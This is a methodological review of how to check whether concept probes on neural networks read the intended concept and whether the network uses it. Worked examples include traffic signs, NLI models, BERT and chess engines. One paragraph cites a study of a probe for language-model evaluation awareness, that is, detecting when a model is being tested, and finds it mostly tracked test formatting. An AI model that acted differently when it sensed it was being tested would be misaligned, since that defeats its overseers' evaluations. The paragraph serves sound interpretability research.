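In *Decorrelating Semantic Visual Attributes by Resisting the Urge to Share*, Jayaraman, Sha and Grauman (2014) raise two objections to selecting features within classes. It leaves few examples per class, so chance correlations can mislead the classifier, and it requires a label for every image, which is expensive. The first objection is less serious if the experimenter trains on images from many classes, balanced within each class, and uses single classes only for testing.

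A trivial concept such as "octagonal" can't pass this test, because it does not vary within any class. AUROC is undefined for every class, since it needs images both with and without the concept. Accuracy can be calculated but means nothing, because a probe that answers "octagonal" for every stop sign scores 100% whether it detects the outline, the lettering or the class. In the notation of information theory, with *H* for the activations, *C* for the concept and *Y* for the class,

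$$I(C;H \mid Y) \le H(C \mid Y) = 0$$

Once the class is known, no uncertainty about the concept remains for the activations to reduce. The same is true of "blue ground".

Some trivial concepts vary within a class. For example, a probe for "passenger train" can be tested within type B, which also includes long freight trains. Variation that comes only from labelling accidents is not enough. A probe that picked out the four stop-sign images not labelled as showing the word "STOP" might only be detecting blur.

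A within-class test rules out the class as the explanation, but other correlates may remain. For example, stop signs with a visible pole may have more space below them than stop signs without one, so a probe for the pole could be detecting that space instead.

### Testing on held-out classes

If an image's class determines whether the concept is present, the only way to rule out class recognition with the collection's own images is to test the probe on classes left out of its training set. For "blue ground", the experimenter removes one blue type, such as "keep left", and several types that aren't blue, trains the probe on the rest, and tests it on the removed types. The experimenter repeats this for each of the eight blue types.

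The types without blue have to be held out too, or the probe could recognise them from training. They should also be round, because all eight blue types are round and a probe for "circular" would otherwise pass. There are only eight results, however many photographs there are of each type, so it is best to report them all. Jayaraman and colleagues had more classes, and trained their attribute classifiers on 100 species in the CUB collection and tested them on the other 100.

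The network was trained on all 43 sign types, including those held out from the probe. Its late layers may therefore represent "keep left" with a pattern that has little in common with the patterns for the other blue signs, in which case the probe would fail. If the probe succeeds, the representations of the blue types must share something in the probed layer.

All eight blue sign types also have white arrows, and no other type in the collection does, so a probe that detects white arrows instead of blue would pass every round of the test. To tell the two apart, the experimenter would need pictures from outside the collection, such as the German cycle-path sign, which has a white bicycle on a blue disc. A failure is also ambiguous, because the probe may have learned seven separate patterns even if the layer also has a common one for blue.

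This method does not work for "octagonal", because holding out the stop sign would leave no octagons to train on. The experimenter would have to make new test images, such as an octagon with a different word in it or a circle with the word "STOP".

### Hard negatives

A hard negative is an image that lacks the concept but contains things that usually accompany it, such as an empty meadow for "horse". To find such images, the experimenter runs the probe on many pictures without horses and looks at those with the highest scores. If most of them show grass, the experimenter collects new pictures of grass without horses and measures how often the probe flags them. If the probe flags 8% of ordinary horse-free images but 40% of empty meadows, it is relying partly on grass, or on something that comes with it.

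The new pictures should be chosen because they show grass without horses, regardless of how the probe scores them. Pictures chosen because they fooled the probe will always make it look bad. Pictures of horses without grass are also worth testing, because a probe that relies on grass will miss some of them.

Adding some hard negatives to the training set, while keeping others for testing, can also improve the probe. Giving them extra weight has a similar effect. Heidemann and colleagues trained a model to detect the many-sided ball on pictures where its correlation with the ring was 0.94. Giving 14 times the usual weight to pictures with only one of the two shapes raised accuracy on independent test pictures from 71.9% to 80.6%, which was still lower than the accuracy of a model trained without the correlation.

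Some probes benefit less from positive examples that lack the correlate. One simple kind takes the difference between the average activations with and without the concept. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues point out that if 99 of 100 positive examples contain the correlate, the one exception hardly changes the average. A logistic regression, by contrast, can adjust its boundary to fit that exception.

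### Separating the concept from its likeliest correlate

When a concept has an obvious correlate, the experimenter can train a new probe to tell the two apart. Konz, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) did this in *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data* for "high-low frequencies", places where fine detail meets a smooth area, such as fur against a plain background. They had trained their first probes to tell images with this feature from random ones. But such images nearly always contain a boundary, so the probes might have been detecting boundaries.

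To check, Konz and colleagues collected images that strongly activated boundary and curve detectors in another network, then trained new probes to distinguish these from the high-low-frequency images. The new probes were right about 75% to 90% of the time, depending on the layer, and the researchers concluded that their original probes could distinguish the concept from simple boundaries.

The evidence for that conclusion is thin. There were only 20 validation images, so each one counts for five percentage points. The test also only shows that the layer contains information separating the two kinds of image. The original probes did not need that information to tell high-low frequencies from random images, and may not have used it. A more direct test would be to run the original probes on boundary images without high-low frequencies. If the probes flag most of those images, they are detecting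 boundaries.

The most thorough check uses all four combinations of concept and correlate. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, did this for a probe meant to detect whether a language model is being tested. The probe flagged 98.8% of real test questions, but also 94.5% of ordinary user requests rewritten in the format of a test. When the training data included all four combinations of purpose and format, the share of rewritten requests it flagged fell to 7.2%.

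A check that takes less work is to score each probe on the labels of every other concept. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) did this for language models and found that probes were nearly perfect on their own concept and no better than chance on unrelated ones. The concepts must vary independently in the test data. In the traffic-sign data, the labels for "octagonal" and "STOP" almost always match, so even a perfect probe for "octagonal" would score about 100% on the labels for "STOP".

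### Localisation maps

For an image network, it is also possible to see which parts of a picture produce the probe's answer. Many layers keep a coarse grid of locations, with several activations at each. A linear probe's score is a sum over all of them, so it can be divided among the locations. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues calculate the share for row *i* and column *j* as

$$\phi_{ij} = \frac{b}{RS} + \sum_{k} w_{kij}\,h_{kij}$$

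where *h* stands for the activations, *w* for the probe's weights and *b* for its constant, which is spread evenly over the *R* rows and *S* columns. The index *k* runs over the activations at one location. The shares add up to the probe's score (before it is converted to a probability), and the map highlights the locations where the share is positive.

The maps for the "building" probe often highlighted the upper corners of the picture. The researchers suspect that the probe was detecting sky, which would suggest an outdoor scene. Other visualisations of the probe had not made this clear. The pattern became much less common when the researchers summed each feature over all locations before training, so that the probe could not treat corners differently.

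On average, only 16% of the positive evidence for the standard probes fell inside the object's outline. Many of the objects are small, so this figure should be compared with the share of the image they cover. Each location in a late layer also draws on a wide area of the image, so evidence just outside a horse's outline may still come from the horse.

A map can't separate two features in the same place, such as a stop sign's outline and its colour, but editing the image sometimes can. Heidemann and colleagues removed the bill from a photograph of a bird, and their model still confidently predicted concepts such as the bill's colour and length. For two of the three concepts they show, it remained confident even when the whole head was missing. Editing an image may disrupt the activations, as with the pasted backgrounds, but disruption alone is unlikely to explain why a model keeps giving the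 same confident answer.

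## Interpreting high accuracy on a concept the task does not need

Suppose a probe for "visible pole" passes all of these checks. It does read the concept, although a pole has no bearing on what a sign means. This does not show that the network relies on poles, because it could represent them without using them to classify signs.

Researchers used to routinely infer that a model uses a property if a probe can detect it, and some hoped that probes would "pinpoint the information a model is relying upon". Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested this inference by training networks on data in which the property could not help with the task, then probing for it.

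### Holding a property constant

Their networks performed natural language inference, the task of classifying whether one sentence (the hypothesis) follows from another (the premise), contradicts it, or does neither. The data came from MultiNLI, a collection with 392,702 training pairs. The researchers probed for the tense of the main verb and the number (singular or plural) of its subject and of its object.

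For each property, the researchers built a control dataset, a subset of MultiNLI in which the property has the same value in every sentence. The three datasets contained 69,652 pairs with both main verbs in the past tense, 102,452 with singular subjects, and 43,178 with singular objects. A property that never varies can't help a network tell the labels apart. For comparison, the researchers trained the same kinds of network on random samples of MultiNLI of equal size, in which the property varied.

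They then froze the networks and trained probes on separate sentences, split evenly between the property's two values. The key words in the probes' test sentences did not occur in their training sentences, so a probe could not succeed by memorising that "walked" is past tense.

The table gives results for one of the four networks, a BiLSTM, which reads a sentence word by word in both directions. This version averages the resulting activations over the sentence. Its word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words, were either pretrained on other text or initialized randomly.

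| Property | Pretrained, property varied | Pretrained, property constant | Random, property varied | Random, property constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9% | 82.8% | 63.8% | 63.1% |
| Subject number | 79.5% | 78.8% | 68.5% | 69.1% |
| Object number | 76.1% | 75.5% | 63.9% | 63.8% |

Whether the property varied made almost no difference. The probes on pretrained embeddings did 0.8 points better when it varied, on average over all four networks and three properties, and the largest gap was 2.6 points.

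The embeddings mattered far more. When random embeddings replaced the pretrained ones, accuracy fell by about 20 points for tense and by 10 to 12 for the other two properties. Much of the information the probe found was therefore in the network before training on inference problems began. Accuracy with random embeddings was still well above the 50% expected from guessing, so pretraining does not fully explain the result.

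These results show that a probe can score above 80% on a property that was of no use in training. Ravichander and colleagues sometimes go further and say that probes give the same score whether or not a network needs the property. The results don't show this, because nobody established that tense is needed for ordinary MultiNLI, and tense may have been of little use to either network. The properties were also only roughly constant. The rules for sorting sentences by tense agreed with the probing data's labels 89% of the time, so some present-tense sentences probably ended up among the past-tense ones.

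*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2022) lists the control dataset as a component of the probing framework, alongside random-label control tasks. A control dataset takes more compute than most baselines because the network itself has to be retrained. For the traffic signs, a control for "visible pole" would be a network trained only on photographs that show a pole. "Blue ground" cannot be controlled this way, because keeping it constant would mean dropping either the eight blue sign types or the other 35, which would change the task the network learns.

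### A task with known requirements

If a property is constant in the training data, training does not push a model to keep or discard it. It is also hard to establish which properties a real language task requires. Ravichander and colleagues therefore invented a task with a known rule and varied a property that the rule did not use.

The premise and the hypothesis are strings of the letters *a* and *b*, at most 30 characters long. A pair counts as entailed if both strings begin with the same letter, so "a" entails "ab" but not "ba". The researchers then inserted the character *c* into some strings, never as the first character, and later probed for its presence. The four versions of the data, with 20,000 training pairs each, differ only in which strings receive a *c*.

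The information *c* gives about the label follows from the construction. The table assumes that each string is equally likely to begin with *a* or *b*, independently of the other string, so the label has an entropy of 1 bit.

| Version | Strings that receive a *c* | Bits from *c* in one string | Bits from *c* in both strings | Bits from *c* in the premise and the hypothesis's first letter | Probe accuracy for *c* |
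|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | A random half | 0 | 0 | 0 | 90.3% |
| Uncorrelated | Premises beginning with *a* | 0 | 0 | 1 | 93.6% |
| Partial | All strings beginning with *a* | 0 | 1 | 1 | 91.1% |
| Full | Both strings of every entailed pair | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |

In the noise version, *c* carries no information about the label, alone or in any combination. In the full version, it is a trivial concept because a *c* in either string means the pair is entailed.

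The other two versions are less simple than their names suggest. In the uncorrelated version, a premise with a *c* begins with *a*, but the hypothesis may begin with either letter, so both labels remain equally likely. Combined with the hypothesis's first letter, however, the *c* determines the label, so a network could use it in place of the premise's first letter.

In the partial version, a pair is entailed if both strings have a *c* or neither does, so knowing whether each string has a *c* is enough to determine the label. Ravichander and colleagues state that the network must still check for an initial *b*, but the lack of a *c* already implies one. Their published baseline for this version, which always guesses the more common answer about *c*, is listed as 99.8% accurate, but the construction as described implies about 50%. The data may not match the description, so this version's row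 deserves little weight.

The network, a BiLSTM with 200 hidden units, got 100% of the labels right in every version. The probe was a small neural network whose own training and test strings contained *c* at random, so neither the label nor the first letter predicted *c*. A probe that detected only those correlates would have scored about 50%.

The noise version is the clearest case of what Ravichander and colleagues call incidental encoding. The probe detected *c* with 90.3% accuracy, although *c* was useless for the task. *c* cannot have misled the network, which answered every test pair correctly whether or not a *c* was present. Without a probe score for an untrained BiLSTM, it is unclear whether training made *c* easier to detect or merely failed to erase it.

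### Zero information does not mean zero use

The first letter of a single string also carries 0 bits of information about the label. But in the noise version, no network can do the task without the first letters, which determine the label only in combination, like the two light switches.

Counting labels for each concept separately gives the same result for *c* and for the premise's first letter. A probe would presumably detect both, so it would not distinguish them either. But the network can ignore *c* and has to use the letter, so a network may use a concept even if that concept, on its own, gives no information about the label.

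Joint information separates the two here, because the first letters together carry 1 bit of information about the class and *c* never adds any. This works because the task has so few concepts. For photographs, nobody can list every feature that might combine with "visible pole", so its independence from the class makes it only a likely candidate for a concept the network ignores.

Ravichander and colleagues also tried to remove *c* by training the network to predict the labels while making *c* undetectable to a second classifier, which was trained on the network's activations. In the noise version, this classifier ended up no better than chance, but a newly trained probe still detected *c* with at least 94.5% accuracy at every setting. If such training removes a concept and the network keeps its accuracy, the network does not need the concept. But failing to remove a concept is not evidence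 that the network needs it, because removal failed here even though *c* was a character that was pure noise.

A network can also retain traces of a feature it appears to have lost. In *Hidden, Not Deleted*, Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) studied a small network that compresses and reconstructs its inputs. Even when a feature no longer appeared in the network's output, more flexible predictors could still detect traces of it, and restoring a single constant brought back part of the output.

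### Why unneeded concepts persist

The simplest explanation for high probe accuracy on a concept the task does not need is that the concept was in the input and the network did not remove it. Even layers with random weights can preserve such information, as Hermann and Lampinen (2020) found in *What shapes feature representations?* They used pictures of a large letter made up of small copies of another letter. From the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet, a linear probe identified either letter with over 60% accuracy, compared with 4.3% for guessing. In a second dataset of coloured, textured shapes, a probe identified the colour perfectly.

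In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that in a standard language model with random starting weights, two different prompts almost surely produce different activations at the last word, and that any finite amount of ordinary training preserves this. They also ran billions of comparisons on six models and found no two prompts with the same activations. In principle, every property of the prompt can therefore be recovered from those activations, whether or not the model needs it. This result does not explain why a simple probe can read so many of these properties.

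Spare capacity partly explains high probing accuracy on a concept the task does not need. Ravichander and colleagues varied the size of their string network from 10 to 600 hidden units. Accuracy on the task stayed about the same, but probes found *c* less easily in the smaller networks. A narrow network cannot encode everything about its input, and leaving out a character that does not affect the label does the least harm to its accuracy on the task.

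Interpretation also depends on how much training changes the network. According to *Coarse-Graining Hidden Representations* (2026), the features of extremely wide networks can barely change during training, so the hidden layer is essentially inherited from its random starting weights. Researchers call this lazy learning. In rich learning, training reorganises the hidden layer around the task. *Emergent Riemannian geometry over learning discrete computations on continuous manifolds* (2025) compares the two on an exclusive-or task. Rich networks ignored irrelevant inputs, while lazy ones projected every input into the hidden layer at random. Finite networks fall in between, and it is rarely obvious from a network's accuracy which kind it is closer to.

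Training can also build features that look useless. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, asked why language models compute features that don't help to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). They identified two routes besides direct usefulness:

- Pre-caching: later positions in a text can read the activations at earlier ones, so training rewards storing a feature now that will help later.
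- Circuit sharing: the same weights operate at every position, so a feature that helps at one position gets computed at the others as well.

The researchers used two artificial tasks, each with a feature that was not useful during the first part of the sequence. When they blocked both routes, probes detected the feature in that part much less reliably.

Rofin and colleagues then trained a network to predict legal moves in the board game Othello and probed it for the state of each square. Probes were less accurate on squares that have no effect on which moves are legal next. This gap appeared at every layer and grew with depth, but the probes still did better than chance on those squares. By tracing how each training step changed the features, they found that direct usefulness contributed nothing measurable to the features for the irrelevant squares, while the other two routes both did. A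 square that is irrelevant to this move may matter for the next one, so a claim that a concept is unneeded should specify the output.

Image classifiers probably share circuits too. A filter that detects blue helps identify eight types of sign, but it runs on every photograph, so it also responds to a patch of sky above a stop sign.

### What training suppresses

In *Vision CNNs trained to estimate spatial latents learned similar ventral-stream-aligned representations*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024) trained image networks on computer-generated scenes to estimate a single property, such as an object's distance or its category. They found evidence that variation in the other properties helped the networks represent those properties better, though one might expect it to teach the networks to ignore them. Networks trained for different targets ended up with very similar activations until the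 last few layers.

Hermann and Lampinen found only partial suppression. They trained networks to classify the coloured, textured shapes by one of the three features, with the other two varying independently. The target feature became easier to read than in the untrained network, unless probe accuracy was already at the ceiling. The other two became harder to read, but probe accuracy for them stayed above chance. A probe's score for an unneeded concept can therefore be high and still be lower than before training, which makes the untrained network an especially useful baseline here. If "visible pole" scores 85% before training and 75% after, training has made the concept harder to read, and 75% is poor evidence that the network relies on it.

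Suppression can also affect concepts that are sufficient for the task. When each shape always had its own colour, either feature alone determined the class. The networks favoured colour, and shape was sometimes harder to read after training than before. They likewise favoured shape over texture. In both cases, the favoured feature was the one that had been easier to read from the untrained network. Similarly, a traffic-sign network might represent the lettering on stop signs well and their outline poorly, although both are trivial concepts.

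The meaning of a high score depends on how complicated the concept is. In another experiment, Hermann and Lampinen gave a network 32 binary inputs. Half of them determined an easy feature, which a linear layer could compute, and the other half determined a difficult one, which required an exclusive-or. A probe recovered a single input with about 80% accuracy even when that input did not help predict the label. It recovered the difficult feature reliably only when the network was relying on that feature. High accuracy on a concept that the network has to compute is therefore better evidence of use than high accuracy on one that is plain in the input, such as a colour or the character *c*. This evidence is not conclusive, because the state of an Othello square also has to be computed from the moves.

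Large recent models retain a lot of information that the task does not need. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) showed pictures to three models that process both images and text, and asked for a one-word answer on whether a certain object was present. When the question was about something else, a linear probe on the best layer still detected whether the picture contained a person with 93% to 94% accuracy, against 50% for guessing. In computer-generated scenes, probes could also estimate the number of background objects. They were only 56% to 87% accurate on the materials, colours, sizes and shapes of those objects, so the paper's description of "near-ceiling accuracy" is an overstatement.

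Fedzechkina and colleagues mention two reasons to expect a model to keep information the task does not need: residual connections help preserve information from earlier layers, and a general-purpose model has to handle questions that aren't known in advance. Only the narrowest part of the output, the scores for "Yes" and "No", was nearly free of surplus information. The probe could not tell from those two scores alone whether there was a person in the picture, but it was right 73% to 84% of the time when given the several dozen highest word scores.

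A network may also use a concept that its task does not need. *An image-computable model of speeded decision-making* (2024) describes networks that had to report the direction of a target surrounded by distractors. Their deeper layers progressively suppressed the distractors' direction and the layout of the display, though not completely, and these features still affected the responses. A probe's accuracy does not establish whether the task needs a concept or whether the network uses it.

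### Comparing scores

A higher probe score may not indicate a more important concept. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a network trained to report two features, one easy and one hard, which learned both perfectly. In the layer just before the output, the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variation in the activations and the hard one for about 5%, although the network needed both equally. Variation is not the same as probe accuracy, but a probe trained on few examples or noisy activations is more likely to miss a feature that accounts for little of the variation.

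Comparisons between networks have a similar problem. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) used probes to measure how well 32 language models represent the grammatical structure of sentences, then tested whether the models preferred grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones. The probes' accuracy did not predict the models' performance, even though the test required knowledge of grammar.

There is a parallel in human vision. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) cites work in which researchers could decode an object's category from much of the visual system, but only some of those areas predicted how people categorised it. The paper recommends linking any decoded information to later processing or to behaviour.

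### What such a score is good for

The probe's result is still valid. A score of 90% for "visible pole" means that anyone with access to the activations can detect poles, however the information got there. A road authority that wants to reuse the traffic-sign network to find damaged posts needs to know this. Ravichander and colleagues defend probing on these grounds and limit their criticism to claims about how a network does its original task.

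*Readout Representation* (2025) goes further and defines a representation by what can be recovered from it, regardless of what caused it. On that definition the network represents poles whether or not it uses them. The definition is harmless as long as nobody confuses it with the ordinary sense of "represents", which suggests that the network uses the information.

High accuracy on a concept the task does not need can also warn of a privacy leak. Fedzechkina and colleagues point out that a model's owner may assume that users can't learn more than the answer reveals. In their tests, probes did better than chance after only 100 queries, even with just the 20 highest word scores, a number that many commercial services expose. Such a leak matters to the person in the picture whether or not the model needed the information.

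A low score can be more informative about use than a high one, because a network can't use information that its activations don't contain. According to *Representation in large language models* (2025), if every probe anyone tries fails, that is strong but not conclusive evidence that neither the concept nor a close correlate is present. The evidence is strongest when the probes include non-linear ones, have plenty of examples, and succeed on other concepts at the same layer.

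## Testing whether the network uses the concept

A network uses a concept if the concept affects its output, so to test for use, the experimenter has to change something and see whether the output changes too. The experimenter can push the activations towards the concept, remove the concept from them, or train a new network on data without the concept. Training a new network takes the most compute.

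### Pushing the activations towards the concept

Kim and colleagues called their test of this kind Testing with Concept Activation Vectors, or TCAV. It starts from a linear probe. The vector *v* has length 1, is perpendicular to the probe's boundary and points to the side where the concept is present. If *s*ₖ is the score that the later layers compute for class *k* from the activations *h*(*x*), the sensitivity of that score to the concept is

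$$S_k(x) = \lim_{\varepsilon \to 0} \frac{s_k\big(h(x)+\varepsilon v\big) - s_k\big(h(x)\big)}{\varepsilon} = \nabla s_k\big(h(x)\big)\cdot v$$

A positive value means that a tiny push towards "striped" raises the score for "zebra". The TCAV score is the share of the class's images, *X*ₖ, for which this happens:

$$\text{TCAV}_k = \frac{|\{x \in X_k : S_k(x) > 0\}|}{|X_k|}$$

If the push raises the zebra score in 180 of 200 zebra pictures, the TCAV score is 0.9. A random direction should score 0.5 on average.

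Any set of pictures, even a meaningless one, produces some direction. Kim and colleagues therefore retrain the probe, typically 500 times, each time against a different batch of random pictures, and test whether the scores differ consistently from 0.5. In one layer, they discarded a high score for "dotted" in the zebra class because it failed this test.

They also tested TCAV where they could check what the networks relied on. They trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written on each, and varied how often the caption was right. Then they removed the captions, so that a network that had relied on them would do badly. All four networks recognised cabs mainly by the picture, and the TCAV scores matched this. For cucumbers, the networks differed in what they relied on, and the TCAV scores differed accordingly. TCAV does not always work this well, since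 a similar derivative had the wrong sign in Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili's test with dogs and cats.

### What can spoil a sensitivity score

The TCAV score depends only on whether each sensitivity is positive, so a negligible effect counts as much as a large one. In a network's last layer, the class score is a weighted sum of the activations, with weights *w*ₖ, so the sensitivity is *w*ₖ · *v* for every image and the TCAV score can only be 0 or 1. If the network does not use the concept, *w*ₖ · *v* is close to zero, and small errors in *v* determine whether the TCAV score is 0 or 1.

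*On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) shows that adding examples reduces the variance of the sensitivities but may not reduce the variance of the TCAV score, because of images whose true sensitivity is zero. Averaging the score over many directions can reduce this variance, but *α-TCAV* (2026) points out that it takes more computation and produces underconfident scores. It is simpler to report the size of the sensitivities next to the score.

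The direction also depends on the choice of pictures without the concept. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept activation vectors*, found that this dependence can be strong, although the choice is fairly arbitrary. A "blue ground" probe trained against random photographs may partly learn "road sign", which it can't do if the other pictures are signs of other colours.

A concept that matters only in combination with another can get a neutral score. For the lamp with two switches, suppose the network's score for "on" is *u* + *d* − 2*ud*, where *u* is 1 if the upstairs switch is up and 0 otherwise, and *d* is defined the same way for the downstairs switch. The sensitivity to the upstairs switch is 1 − 2*d*, which is +1 when the downstairs switch is down and −1 when it is up. Half of the "on" pictures fall into each group, so the TCAV score is 0.5, and the significance test would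 discard a concept that the network needs to classify the pictures correctly.

Trivial concepts have the opposite problem, since a high TCAV score is expected whether or not the network uses the concept. For example, a late-layer probe for "octagonal" may find the direction that separates stop signs from everything else. Pushing activations in that direction raises the score for "stop" even if the network never used the outline.

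Correlations in the test pictures can cause a similar error for other concepts. In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) trained a network to classify skin lesions and then tested it on pictures with an artificial microscope lens pasted in. The lens never appeared in training, so the network can't have learned to rely on it. They varied the lens's correlation with melanoma in the test pictures from 0.30 to 0.94. As the correlation grew, a linear probe's score for the lens rose to as much as 12% of the total for all 18 concepts and classes. Two scores based on concept directions fluctuated but stayed high throughout.

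Their own method, ICON, measures how much of the variation in a layer each concept explains after accounting for the class and the other concepts. The lens explained less than 1% in the last two layers. When they trained networks on pictures in which the lens did accompany melanoma, it explained 43% of the variation in the output scores.

ICON does not intervene on the network, so it can't establish use by itself. The lens accounted for part of the early layers' activations even in the network trained without it, because it was in the pictures. The share of the output scores that a concept accounts for is better evidence of use. Partial *R*², an ordinary regression measure, estimated that share slightly better than ICON in simulated data, with an error of 0.14 against 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. An experimenter with plenty of labelled images could therefore start by regressing the class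 score on the concept, the true class and the other concepts.

### Larger pushes and the placebo problem

Activation patching replaces some of the activations for one input with those from another, or shifts them by the average difference between inputs with and without the concept. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes it as a test of whether the information the probe found is sufficient to produce the behaviour, whereas removal tests what happens without that information.

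In chess, a piece is absolutely pinned if moving it would expose its own king to attack, which the rules forbid. *Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence* (2026) tests whether a 270-million-parameter chess network that plays without searching ahead uses this concept. A linear probe detected pins well above the raw-board, untrained-network and random-label baselines. Shifting the activations along the pin direction also changed the network's estimate of who was winning. By the usual standards, these results would be good evidence that the network uses pins.

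Two controls weakened the evidence that the network uses the concept. The first was a placebo direction for a broader concept, a king in line with an enemy rook, bishop or queen. A shift of the same size along this direction had a larger effect than the original shift, although the two directions were nearly orthogonal. The second was to check whether the original shift changed the move the network recommended. It rarely did, although it often changed which of many buckets the network put its estimate into.

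The placebo was not entirely neutral. Every absolute pin requires such an alignment, and alignments also matter for checks and other threats, so the network may well use them. Still, the result shows that a large effect on the output is not specific to pins. A direction for a related concept is a more useful comparison than a random direction, which is too easy to beat because most random directions have little to do with anything the network computes. In the study, patching had the most effect at a different layer from the one where the probe was most accurate, so an experimenter who picks a layer by probe accuracy may intervene in the wrong place.

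### Removing the concept from the activations

If a network uses a concept, removing it should make the network worse at its task. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested this on BERT's predictions of words in a sentence. For a single probe direction *w* of length 1, removal is a projection:

$$\tilde{h} = h - (w \cdot h)\,w$$

The new activations have no component along *w*, so that probe can no longer distinguish the examples. Another probe might still detect the concept along a different direction. Elazar and colleagues therefore trained a new probe on what was left, removed its directions too, and repeated this until a probe did hardly better than always guessing the most common answer. They then passed the altered activations to BERT's word-prediction layer.

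Any damage to the activations could make predictions worse, so they also removed the same number of random directions for comparison. For the results in the table, BERT's input included the word it had to predict, and its accuracy before any removal was 94%.

| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy | Word accuracy after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role | 738 | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
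| Part of speech, 45 tags | 585 | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 264 | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name, such as person or place | 133 | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

A probe detected the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always guessing the more common answer, yet removing this information slightly improved BERT's word predictions. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation (0.085) with how much removing the property hurt those predictions. Six properties are too few to rule out a real correlation, but phrase boundaries are a clear case of a concept that is detectable in this layer but not needed there to predict words.

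The finding applies only to the last layer and to visible words. When the researchers hid the word, so that BERT had to infer it from the rest of the sentence, removing information about where phrases start lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, slightly below the 57.5% after random removal. Removing it from some of the middle layers lowered accuracy more. BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers and no longer need them by the last.

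The kinds of errors that result can also be informative. Removing the 12 part-of-speech tags cut BERT's accuracy on hidden conjunctions from 78% to 4% and on hidden determiners, such as "the", from 82% to 17%, but on hidden nouns only from 43% to 34%. In the sentences the researchers inspected, BERT's prediction changed from "and" to "rotate" and from "a" to "final". These errors are what one would expect if BERT no longer had information about which kind of word belonged in the gap.

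### Removing too much or too little

BERT represents each word with 768 numbers, so removing 738 directions leaves very little information of any kind. To check whether the procedure had removed more than the intended property, Elazar and colleagues gave the correct labels back to the network and retrained its final step. Accuracy recovered to about 93% or more for five of the properties but only to 74% for grammatical role, so in that case the procedure had evidently removed other information too.

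In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated three of the tests with more precise methods. Mean projection removes one direction per class, the difference between that class's average activations and the average of the rest. LEACE removes everything a linear probe could use while changing the activations as little as possible. The table gives BERT's word accuracy after each kind of removal, with the result for random directions in brackets.

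| Removal method | Grammatical role | 45 tags | 12 tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, repeated projections | 8.7% (4.7%) | 14.6% (4.9%) | 73.0% (90.2%) |
| Mean projection | 79.5% (94.0%) | 65.4% (93.9%) | 86.9% (94.1%) |
| LEACE | 86.8% (93.7%) | 71.0% (94.0%) | 90.2% (94.0%) |

With the original method, random removal lowered accuracy more than targeted removal did in two of the three cases, so those drops don't show whether BERT uses the property. The precise methods still lowered accuracy more than random removal did, which supports the conclusion that BERT uses all three properties. But the effect is far smaller than it first appeared. Removing grammatical role lowers accuracy by 7 to 15 points instead of 85.

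Removal can also be incomplete, because these methods remove only what a linear probe can detect, and later layers may recover the concept from what remains. When Elazar and colleagues removed the 12 tags from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on the layers after it lost only 6 to 13 points. If the network still performs well after the removal, the concept may not have been fully removed. It is therefore best to train a fresh probe, preferably a non-linear one, on the later layers before concluding that the network does not need the concept.

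Some concepts also have no natural "absent" state, which makes removing them a difficult test to interpret. *LIBERTy* (2026) applies LEACE to symptoms, which a patient may lack, but not to gender or occupation, where the alternative to one value is another value. Colour is similar. A road sign without a blue background has a background of another colour, so activations with colour removed may be unlike any the network has processed. Swapping in the activations of a red sign would be easier to interpret.

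Errors in the probe also carry over to the removal. If the probe's direction points partly towards a correlate, as in the example of the horse and the grass, removing that direction also removes some of the correlate.

For a trivial concept, the correlate may be the class itself, and neither of the controls used by Elazar and colleagues would reveal this. Suppose an experimenter removes "octagonal" from the last layer of the traffic-sign network. Because the labels for "octagonal" and "stop" are the same, this removes what the layer needs to recognise stop signs, and accuracy on them collapses. Removing random directions does little harm, and giving the "octagonal" labels back restores accuracy because they identify the stop signs. The experiment therefore passes both controls, even though the network may have recognised every stop sign by its lettering.

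### Retraining without the concept

In *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents*, Pálsson and Björnsson (2024) measured how much a concept contributes by training networks on data that excluded it. They used Stockfish, a world-class chess program with a small neural network that evaluates positions. Chess is suitable because games between the retrained program and the original measure how much strength was lost.

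They chose six concepts, five of them from ordinary chess knowledge, such as having both bishops when the opponent doesn't. The sixth, exactly five pawns on dark squares, was made up to be irrelevant. For each concept, they trained a new network in the usual way but left out every training position that showed the concept, which was always less than 14% of the data. Each retrained program then played 9,000 games against the regular one. The table gives each retrained program's loss in points on the Elo scale, which is used to rate chess players.

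| Concept missing from training | Score against the regular program | Elo points lost |
|---|---|---|
| Queen advantage (only one side has a queen) | 45.5% | 31.6 ± 3.8 |
| Bishop pair advantage | 46.9% | 21.7 ± 3.6 |
| Rook pair advantage | 48.3% | 11.7 ± 3.4 |
| Knight pair advantage | 48.6% | 10.0 ± 3.8 |
| Bishops on opposite colours | 49.0% | 6.7 ± 3.3 |
| Five dark-square pawns | 49.7% | 1.8 ± 3.3 |

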